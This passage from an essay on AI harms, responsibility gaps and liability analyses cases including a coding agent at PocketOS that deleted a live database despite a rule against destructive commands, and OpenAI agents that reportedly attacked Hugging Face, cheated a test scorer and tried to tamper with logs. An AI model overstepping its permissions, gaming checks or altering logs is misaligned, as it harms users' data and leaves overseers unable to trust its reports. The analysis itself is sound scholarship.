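In a scheme written for agents, Chocron and colleagues divide harms by whether the operator intended them, then divide the unintentional ones by source. Agent-side failures include misreading a goal or pursuing a proxy too hard. Operator-side failures include faulty settings and overbroad orders such as "resolve all complaints". In environment-side failures, something the agent reads redirects it. They aim to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. If the operator is not hiding, an investigator can plant a distinctive string of characters where the agent will read it, then ask the company that hosts the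 model to search its logs for that string. A malicious operator might filter the string out, so investigators need subtler markers.

### Five cases under three schemes

The table applies the definitions to cases from earlier sections. Only the last entry in the right-hand column comes directly from a scheme's own paper, which lists the Hugging Face attack among unintentional harms.

| Case | Misuse or accident | Shah and colleagues | Chocron and colleagues |
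|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Accident, because nobody wanted a crash, but Sarao's spoofing was misuse | Structural, because many traders' programs interacted | Operator-side for the fund, which left price out of its rule; environment-side for programs that Sarao's orders misled |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Accident in 2018; neither once Facebook knew of the harm and tolerated it | Misalignment, because the points rewarded the wrong thing; also structural, because parties changed what they posted | Agent-side, because the ranking pursued a proxy too hard |
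| Learned price coordination | Neither, because the programs worked and their owners profited | Structural, because each program's best price depended on its rival | Agent-side if the owners wanted ordinary competition; unclear if they welcomed the high prices |
| PocketOS | Accident, because nobody told the agent to delete anything | Mistake if the agent lacked a crucial fact; misalignment if it had what it needed to know better | Agent-side, because it exceeded its task; operator-side, because it could reach a token that allowed deletion |
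| Hugging Face | Accident, because nobody directed the attack | Misalignment, because some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised | Agent-side, because the agents adopted a harmful intermediate aim |

Several of these classifications are open to question. Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as building up slowly enough that people have plenty of time to respond, but the Flash Crash was over in about half an hour. It counts as a structural harm only if the relevant cause is the way markets came to depend, over years, on fast traders and on links between exchanges.

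Price coordination is hard to classify for a different reason. A structural harm is supposed to be one that a change to a single system would not have prevented. But in the simulations, most of the extra profit disappeared when a program was paired with a new opponent, and in German markets with two competing petrol stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Either seller could therefore probably have ended the high prices alone. The case still seems structural because neither had any reason to do so.

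Sarao's software falls outside Google DeepMind's definition of misuse, which requires a user to act against the developer's intent, because Sarao had hired programmers to build a tool for spoofing. The scheme of Chocron and colleagues handles Facebook's feed poorly. It classifies harm by whether the operator sought it, and Facebook never did, so the harm remains unintentional however long the company knew about it. This is not a serious drawback for tracing an agent, but it makes the scheme a poor guide to how the company behaved.

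### Finding out what a system knew

The system's knowledge matters most in the PocketOS case. The agent could quote a rule against destructive commands, so the rule was available to it. It is less clear whether the agent had any information that the storage volume also held live data. If it had none, the harm depended partly on something outside the system, as with the joke at the funeral.

The agent's later "confession" cannot settle this, but an experiment might. Researchers could set up 200 copies of the task, half with a volume used only for testing and half with a volume that also holds live data, and leave the same clues the agent had in the real case. They could then train a probe, a small program that learns to predict a fact from the numbers inside a model while the model runs. If the probe could tell the two kinds of volume apart in new runs, the information would be present in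 the model. Shah and colleagues would count that as knowing, even if the model could not express it.

The information might still have had no effect. If the agent had deleted 20 of the 100 test volumes and 19 of the 100 shared ones, for example, it would have had the relevant fact but ignored it. In a person, that would look more like carelessness than hostility. It could still be misalignment under Google DeepMind's definition. The paper gives the main driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", but its definition is much wider than that, so the label is not evidence of a hostile machine.

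Access is another obstacle. Crane could repeat the task with the same product, but running the probe requires access to the model's internals. For a commercial model, usually only the developer has that access, and the developer has a stake in the result.

The evidence is stronger for the attack on Hugging Face, because agents wrote down their doubts before going ahead. According to a summary of METR's investigation, the agents also developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats. Their methods included trying to tamper with logs. An agent that alters a log probably has some representation of what the log would show. Tampering also makes the logs less reliable as evidence of anything else.

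Even a full record of an attack would not explain where the behaviour came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and, ideally with independent researchers, to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones and the training conditions that produced those motives. Since an intrinsic reason can lie in the training process, such an investigation could help distinguish misalignment from mistake.

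### Malice, carelessness and incentives

In a discussion below Whittlestone's post, its co-author proposed a simpler approach, based on the idea that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three. Investigators could ask how much each contributed instead of arguing over whether a case was "mostly" one of them. Another suggestion there was to use the law's levels of fault, which range from intent through recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee.

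This approach works well for Facebook's feed. The company never acted out of malice, and it had a strong incentive from the start to keep people commenting, but its knowledge of the harm changed. "Carelessness" may be fair for 2018, but it is the wrong word for 2020, when the company knowingly tolerated the harm. The legal levels are more precise here because they separate recklessness from negligence. The approach also allows different answers for different parties, which is necessary for the Flash Crash because Sarao and the mutual fund had so little in common.

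Its weakness is that all three questions are about people. An investigator could establish how careless PocketOS and Railway had been with the access token and still not know whether the model would delete the next database it could reach. A narrower token would help whether or not it would, but a model that ignores a rule it can quote also needs different training. Investigators should therefore also ask Google DeepMind's question about what the system knew, which is hard to answer but helps determine whether the model needs that training.

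It is also hard to quantify how much each cause contributed. Two careful readers might agree that incentives mattered at Uber but disagree widely about how much. Incident databases need a coarser measure, and the simplest solution is to let one incident carry several labels, each with a date and a named party.

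## Who is morally responsible

A party can contribute to a harm without deserving blame for it. Some philosophers argue that when a machine chose the harmful act, it can be unfair to blame anyone, which leaves a responsibility gap. This argument is most convincing when everyone involved took reasonable care. It is weaker in cases like PocketOS and Facebook's feed, where somebody left a dangerous permission in place or ignored a warning.

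### The argument for a gap

Two papers supply most of the argument. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described the problem for machines that learn. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar case about autonomous weapons and also asked whether people could blame the machine itself. Put together, the reasoning runs:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over the act that caused it and knew the relevant facts.
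2. When a system learns or chooses for itself, its developer and operator may be unable to control or predict the particular act that does the harm.
3. It is then unfair to blame the developer or the operator for that act.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So it is unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias first describes a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody would blame the technician if the vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself, using stored pictures of terrain and its own estimates of how hard each kind was to cross. If it falls into a hole, no bad command from the technician caused the fall, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars.

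Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable in machines that learn while in use. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower has to try things out, so it will sometimes leave an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may know that 97 per cent of its lifts perform close to their best, but Matthias dismisses this as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will work.

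Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not foresee what it would decide after learning from experience. The officer who sent it took a risk, as with firing artillery, but the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the aircraft would mean something only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions but cannot fully answer for them. He concludes that using them would be unethical, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

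Matthias and Sparrow both accept that people can be at fault in ordinary ways. Matthias notes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly warning of their dangers. Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were negligent, and regards the weapons of 2007 as ethically no different from other long-range weapons. The practical question is therefore how many harms cannot be explained by someone's carelessness.

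### Blame for taking the risk

Most replies dispute the first step, the idea that blame requires control over the particular act. A drunk driver cannot predict whether the car will hit a pedestrian, or which one, but people still blame the driver for getting behind the wheel.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do, but is still to blame for not trying to make it safe. Königs infers that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He does not deny that such cases exist, but challenges those who worry about gaps to describe one.

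Statistics also matter under this reply, though Matthias denied that they did. Ashton's point that small risks add up over many actions applies here. An operator that knows how often its agent deletes something valuable can estimate how many tasks will go wrong, though not which ones. That knowledge is enough to make the operator responsible for deciding whether the work is worth the risk.

According to Königs, Johannes Himmelreich counts a case as a responsibility gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. An employee who deleted PocketOS's storage volume on a guess would have been to blame, so that case meets the condition. Whether it is a gap then depends on whether the people at PocketOS, Railway and the agent's developer were at fault. Sven Nyholm argues that machines such as self-driving cars usually act in collaboration with people who supervise them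 and can stop or modify them. He would look for responsibility in those supervisory roles, even when the machine chose the manoeuvre.

Harms that careful people failed to foresee are harder to explain this way. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives the example of a well-run care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower roars outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists.

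Porter first asks whose conduct the injury reflects, and so whom it makes sense to assess morally. Her answer is the people who delegated the task: the manager who put the robot to work, and those who designed and approved it for that purpose. She then asks whether they deserve blame. In her view, they do if they were negligent, or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed. Helping frail residents and sparing staff heavy work might well justify a small risk of injury, but using the same robots to impress visitors would not.

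By this standard, a careful operator can still be blameworthy if the benefit is too trivial or goes to the wrong people. The subscription shop's agent earns the shop money but distresses its customers, so the shop would need a better justification than the care home. The standard is difficult to apply because people can disagree about whether a purpose justifies a risk, especially when nobody has measured the risk.

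### When everyone took care

Suppose the care home used the robot for a good purpose, tested it and supervised it properly. Blaming the home then seems inappropriate, but it would be odd for the manager to tell the injured man that his injury had nothing to do with the home.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is an abundance of responsibility in such cases. By responsibility he means answerability, a duty to explain oneself to the people one has harmed. A person has this duty after causing a harm of a kind they were obliged to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The parents may ask the driver what happened and whether he was careful. Even if he did everything right, it would be disrespectful for him to walk away without answering.

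Many people can be answerable for one accident involving AI. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software makes a car speed up when it detects a gap in fog, and Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car crashes, though neither choice alone would have caused it. Kiener holds both answerable for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it.

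This only partly addresses Matthias and Sparrow's question of whom it is fair to blame, because Kiener agrees that blameless people may owe an answer. But victims often need an answer more than anything else. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the company needed to know what the agents had taken and how they got in, whether or not anyone at OpenAI deserved punishment.

Other philosophers question the claim that a machine cannot be a target of blame. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and argues that practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include machines. For an AI agent, this might mean correcting or retraining it, which could prevent the next deletion. But a model that loses nothing by being retrained is a poor substitute for a person who can apologise and make amends.

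Scholars also disagree about whether a gap would be bad. John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one is suitable to punish. One danger is that they will find a scapegoat. Yet he argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome, because they can relieve people of choices in which every option is wrong. Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a gap in responsibility is by definition something to worry about.

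A more practical worry is that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs replies that carelessness remains blameworthy, so people still have a reason to avoid it. That is right in principle, but outsiders have to discover the carelessness before they can blame anyone for it, and this was hard in both the Kiro and Hugging Face cases. Whichever theory of responsibility is correct, a company that can keep the evidence private may escape blame it deserves.

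### Several gaps and many hands

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
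| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials' explanations to the public | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the will to act on it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

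Closing one responsibility gap may leave another open. A company that accepts blame and pays compensation may still be unable to explain why its system failed, and even a complete explanation of the failure may not make its engineers more careful.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps are older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies create them whenever so many people contribute to an outcome that no one person seems to have caused it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. At Knight Capital, for example, the software made no choice that could have excused anyone, but several people contributed to the failure. One employee missed a server, others left the error emails unread, and years earlier somebody had moved a counter without retesting the old code.

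Delegation to an AI agent brings in more parties, because one company may train the model, another build the agent, a third host the data and a fourth set the task. The agent may also do something none of them considered. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) tries to trace responsibility through such chains. He starts from the premise that an independent party can make promises only about its own behaviour, so whoever receives a request is responsible for accepting it. On this view, the agent is responsible for acting on the model's advice, a storage service for allowing a deletion, and the agent's owner for the agent as a whole. Burgess warns against looking for a human scapegoat, since there may be no traceable link between a decision and any particular person.

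Applied to PocketOS, this view makes Railway responsible for accepting the deletion request, which is helpful because Railway could make deletions reversible and later did. It is less helpful about the owner's responsibility, because much of the dispute is over who the owner is. Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied the model, and PocketOS ran both. Burgess also holds that accepting a tool's terms transfers responsibility for safe use to the user. Clicking through unread terms does not make someone morally responsible for a danger that the supplier understood and they did not, though the claim may be fair as an account of a contract.

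### Blame that falls on the nearest person

When many people contributed to an accident, the public often blames whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, and in doing so protects the technology's reputation.

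One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft until its wings no longer held it up. The correct response was to lower the nose, but the angle had become so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct response seemed to cause the warning.

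American news reports focused on the pilots' errors. Some mentioned only later that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also criticises the certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research on automation shows that people who mostly monitor a machine lose attention and skill, so they may be least prepared when they have to take over.

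Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed its software and manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way to see the malfunction and because the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry. Operators are therefore more likely to be blamed when an accident is public at once and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

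### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Both conditions held in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this crash to illustrate structural causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its full investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table combines the timings in that report with those in *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

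| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's system detected Herzberg |
| 1.5 seconds | The system planned to swerve around what it took for a stationary object |
| 1.2 seconds | The system had recognised a collision course, and the car began to slow gently |
| About 1 second | The safety driver looked up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The system alerted the safety driver |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver began to steer left |

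A car going 45 miles per hour travels more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. But the system never correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, it restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's lane.

Uber switched off the car's built-in Volvo collision warning and automatic brakes whenever its own system was driving. Uber's system would not brake hard once it calculated that a crash was unavoidable, even to reduce the force of the impact. Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene.

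Vasquez had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console and looked towards it for much of the approach. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact, and named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

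Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the driver were possible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for a criminal case against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

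Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and she did not do it. She had a far better chance of preventing the death than the Air France pilots had of understanding their instruments, so it was reasonable to blame her. But the NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its testing unit had no formal safety plan. The company had time to think about these decisions and should have expected a lapse like Vasquez's, so it was unfair that she alone faced prosecution.

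There was also no responsibility gap. People at Uber knew that the system was experimental and would make errors, even though nobody there could have predicted that it would misclassify this woman on this road. Volvo's warning and braking systems could have added protection, but they were switched off. After the crash, Uber left them on while its own software drove.

### When limiting the system would have been cheap

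An operator can easily control what an AI agent can access, even though it often cannot control which steps the agent will choose. PocketOS could not have predicted that its agent would respond to a login problem by deleting a storage volume, but preventing the deletion did not require predicting it. An agent without permission to delete live data cannot delete it, however badly it reasons. The argument for a responsibility gap may show that nobody at PocketOS was to blame for the agent's choice, but someone could still be to blame for giving the agent the means to carry it out.

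Sparrow's officer cannot remove the weapon's ability to kill, because it would then be useless as a weapon. But a coding agent can do most of its work on a copy of the database, and a retention agent can work with a weekly limit on messages. The less a limit would have reduced the agent's usefulness, and the worse the harm it would have prevented, the weaker the excuse that the agent acted unpredictably.

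The companies that supply the tools can share the blame with the operator. Railway designed the process for creating tokens, so it was better placed than Crane's company to see that a token could be too powerful. If a private user installs a commercial agent and keeps its default settings, the company that chose those settings bears most of the responsibility for them. An engineer who gives an agent elevated access to a live system, as the engineer in the Kiro case reportedly did, has less excuse than that user.

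OpenAI had tried to limit its agents before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff had already seen an agent reach the internet during training. That warning makes it harder for the company to argue that it had taken precautions against a danger nobody fully understood.

A real gap in responsibility is more plausible when an agent does harm within sensible limits. Suppose a shop lets its agent send each customer only one message a week, and a manager reads a sample. An ordinary, polite reminder then badly distresses a customer for reasons that nobody at the shop could have known. It would be hard to find anyone to blame, though the shop would still owe that customer an explanation.

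## Who is legally liable

A court can order a company to compensate a distressed customer even if nobody there meant any harm, because most civil claims depend on how much care the company took, whether its product was defective, or on whose behalf the work was done. Criminal offences usually require a guilty mind, so they seldom apply to harm that nobody intended.

### Four routes

| Route | What someone has to prove | State of mind required |
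|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | None, but what the defendant knew or should have known matters |
| Defective product | The product was defective and caused the harm | None, although some tests for a bad design resemble a test of care |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a civil wrong in the course of the job | None for the employer |
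| Criminal offence | The defendant committed a forbidden act with a guilty mind | Usually intent, knowledge or recklessness |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that giving an agent a password with more limited access costs $100 in staff time. Without this precaution, the agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of deleting data worth $100,000 to other firms. The expected loss is $500, so skipping the precaution is negligent under the formula. Courts treat the formula as a guide because they rarely have such figures.

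American product law distinguishes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed or that the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A developer would then be liable for bad data even if it had checked the data carefully.

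An employer is liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong, so the rule applies only by analogy. The question is then whether the employer would have to pay if a human employee had done the same thing. Herbosch cites a 2023 article by Mihailis Diamantis that proposes such a "labor model" for companies' algorithms.

Criminal law fits these cases least well, because the main American hacking statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Stan (2026) points out in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had broken in. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if staff had watched the break-in and let it continue.

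Claimants often bring several civil claims at once. When Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, its claims included negligence, strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also asked the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct.

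### PocketOS under the three civil routes

Suppose the car rental firms that lost their bookings when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database had sued everyone involved.

| Defendant | Negligence | Defective product | Employer's liability by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the operator | Fairly strong: a token that could delete live data was within the agent's reach | Weak: PocketOS used the agent but did not sell it | Strong: the agent was doing PocketOS's work |
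| Cursor, the tool-maker | Arguable: a written rule against destructive commands may not be enough if a forced confirmation would have been cheap | Arguable: the same omission could be a design defect | Weak: Cursor supplied the "worker" but did not direct the job |
| Anthropic, the model developer | Harder: the firms would have to show what further training or warning was reasonable | Possible: the model could count as a defective component | Very weak: Anthropic resembles a school that trained the employee |

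PocketOS would reply that it did not know what the token could do. This ignorance would not defeat a negligence claim if a reasonable company would have checked, but it would give PocketOS grounds to blame Railway, which designed the tokens. Railway later made deletions reversible, but American courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence. They may admit it to show that the improvement was feasible if the defendant denies this.

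The employer analogy avoids much of this dispute. An employee who guessed that a deletion was safe, against written instructions, would have been careless while doing an assigned job, and an act can still be part of the job even if it breaks the employer's rules. By this analogy, PocketOS would be liable even if its own precautions had been reasonable. But no established rule makes a company liable for software on this basis, so the firms would be asking the court to extend the law.

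The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, because American courts often reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial loss and have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The firms might do better to sue PocketOS for breach of contract, which usually requires no proof of carelessness, though software contracts commonly limit what a customer can recover. Because Railway later restored the data, the claim would mainly cover a weekend of disruption.

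### What judges and juries have decided

In *B2C2 v Quoine*, Singapore's courts had to decide what knowledge to attribute to a trading program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. The exchange then automatically closed some customers' positions at B2C2's fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

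Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the price was an obvious mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known it. The trial judge looked at the state of mind of the programmer who had chosen the fallback price, since the software only followed fixed rules. In 2020 a majority of the Court of Appeal took the same approach, asking whether the programmer had known that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and had meant to profit from such a mistake. It found that he had not, so Quoine had broken its contract.

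One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious. His test seems better suited to AI agents. The B2C2 program always gave the same response to the same inputs, so its programmer's thoughts were a reasonable guide to its behaviour. If a language model deletes a database, its programmers may never have considered such an act, but a person reading the log afterwards can still recognise a mistake.

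Air Canada's liability in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) did not depend on anyone's state of mind. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply after buying his ticket. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

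The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The decision does not bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement to a customer, and negligence law has long allowed people to recover financial losses caused by such statements, so the decision would not help the car rental firms much.

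U.S. juries have considered cases about systems that worked as designed. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, in a case brought by a young woman who said that compulsive use since childhood had damaged her mental health. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties under a consumer protection law. Both companies disputed the findings against them.

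Neither jury had to find that a company wanted to harm children. Even the punitive award in California required only "malice, oppression or fraud", and malice under California law includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Like "willfully" in the Knight Capital order, "malice" covers people who never wanted the result. But these verdicts concern children's use of the platforms. Someone suing over a feed that made politics more hostile would struggle to show any injury of their own.

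### How general may the description of the harm be?

A negligence claim can fail if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and almost any harm can seem foreseeable or unforeseeable depending on how it is described. The PocketOS deletion can be described in at least three ways.

| Description | Could a reasonable company have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent does some kind of damage | Certainly, but the same is true of nearly every accident with an agent |
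| An agent with permission to delete live data deletes it by mistake | Yes, at least since the widely reported Replit deletion in July 2025 |
| An agent fixing a login problem finds a token in an unrelated file and erases a storage volume along with its backups | Probably not |

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasise the particular chain of events, as lawyers did long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left open, and an explosion burned him. Britain's highest court held the workmen's employer liable because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided a year later, a lid fell into a vat of hot liquid and caused an eruption that burned a worker. He lost because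 the English court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which was foreseeable.

Herbosch thinks existing law can handle AI with some refinement. As Abungu summarises his view, a developer or user can be liable as long as the category of harm was foreseeable. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar Abungu discusses, also wants judges to consider whether someone could have anticipated the general risk. Other scholars warn that two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

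Abungu also supports a broad approach, but for a different reason. He argues that a system's unpredictability results from "abstraction choices", meaning developers' decisions to favour accuracy and efficiency over how well people can understand and predict the system. Developers often say that nobody could have predicted what their system would do, but it would be unfair to let them escape liability because of a feature they chose.

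Abungu's proposal concerns personal injuries and mainly changes the first stage of a negligence case, where a court decides whether the defendant owed a duty. In some American states, that decision depends heavily on whether the particular harm was foreseeable. Abungu wants courts in those states to accept as a general rule that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The injured person would still have to prove, on the facts of the case, that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness was closely enough linked to the injury. In his example, a home agent turns on a stove at night and starts a fire. Under his proposal, the developer could no longer win at the outset by arguing that nobody had foreseen this particular fire.

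The argument about choice is strongest where the developer had a more predictable system that would have done the job. For many tasks that people now give to language models, no predictable system is as capable, so the choice was whether to release the model at all. The argument is also weak against an operator such as PocketOS, which made none of the decisions that shaped the model. For operators, the second description in the table seems about right, and it is specific enough to suggest limiting the agent's permissions as a precaution.

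### What the new statutes change

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers all three PocketOS defendants in the table.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but they may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. A company can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this, which is often the more serious defence. Air Canada's experience suggests that the autonomy argument was weak even without a statute. AB 316 mainly saves injured people the trouble of defeating that argument, and does not resolve the dispute over how to describe the harm.

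The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and requires courts to take account of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

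The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect and its causal link to the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely. A manufacturer generally has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence in some circumstances. Manufacturers could therefore still avoid liability by arguing that no one could have foreseen how a system would behave.

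Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Someone whose agent erased their family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them. The car rental firms could not claim for their bookings, and the subscription shop's customers could not claim for ordinary distress alone.

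A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people sue careless operators as well as manufacturers. It would have allowed courts in some cases to presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on an operator's carelessness therefore still depend on each country's own law.

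### For and against strict liability

Some lawyers want strict liability to extend much further. One proposal that Herbosch cites would apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, to AI. Supporters point out that an injured person rarely has access to a company's logs and training records, and so may be unable to prove carelessness even when it occurred. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of.

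The liability rule can also affect whether a company uses an agent at all. Suppose an agent causes others an expected loss of $500 a year, and the only precaution costs $800. Skipping the precaution is not negligent, because the precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent. If the agent earns its operator $300 a year, the operator will keep using it under a negligence rule, even though it does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the operator would expect to pay $500 a year in damages and would stop using the agent.

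The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the agent also provides $400 a year in benefits to people who pay nothing for them. Its total value is $700, which is more than the harm it does. Strict liability would still make the operator stop using it, because the operator receives only $300 of that value. Herbosch calls this problem benefit externalization and considers it one of the few real difficulties that AI creates for liability law. A medical system that helps to control an infectious disease benefits many people besides the hospital that runs it.

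Another objection is that if the model developer had to cover every loss, operators would have less reason to restrict an agent's access, which they can often do with little effort. A small developer might also go bankrupt before compensating anyone, while a large one could buy insurance, so the rule might favour the largest companies. Herbosch also argues that people who call for a new system exaggerate how unusual AI is. He compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused to the same difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

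Strict liability seems most justified when the injured person had no part in choosing the system and could not guard against it. Herbosch contrasts a driver who decides to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their treatment. The patient has the better claim to be compensated without having to prove carelessness. Similarly, if a business gives an agent access to its own database and the agent causes harm, the customers would have a better claim than the business.

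### California's case against OpenAI

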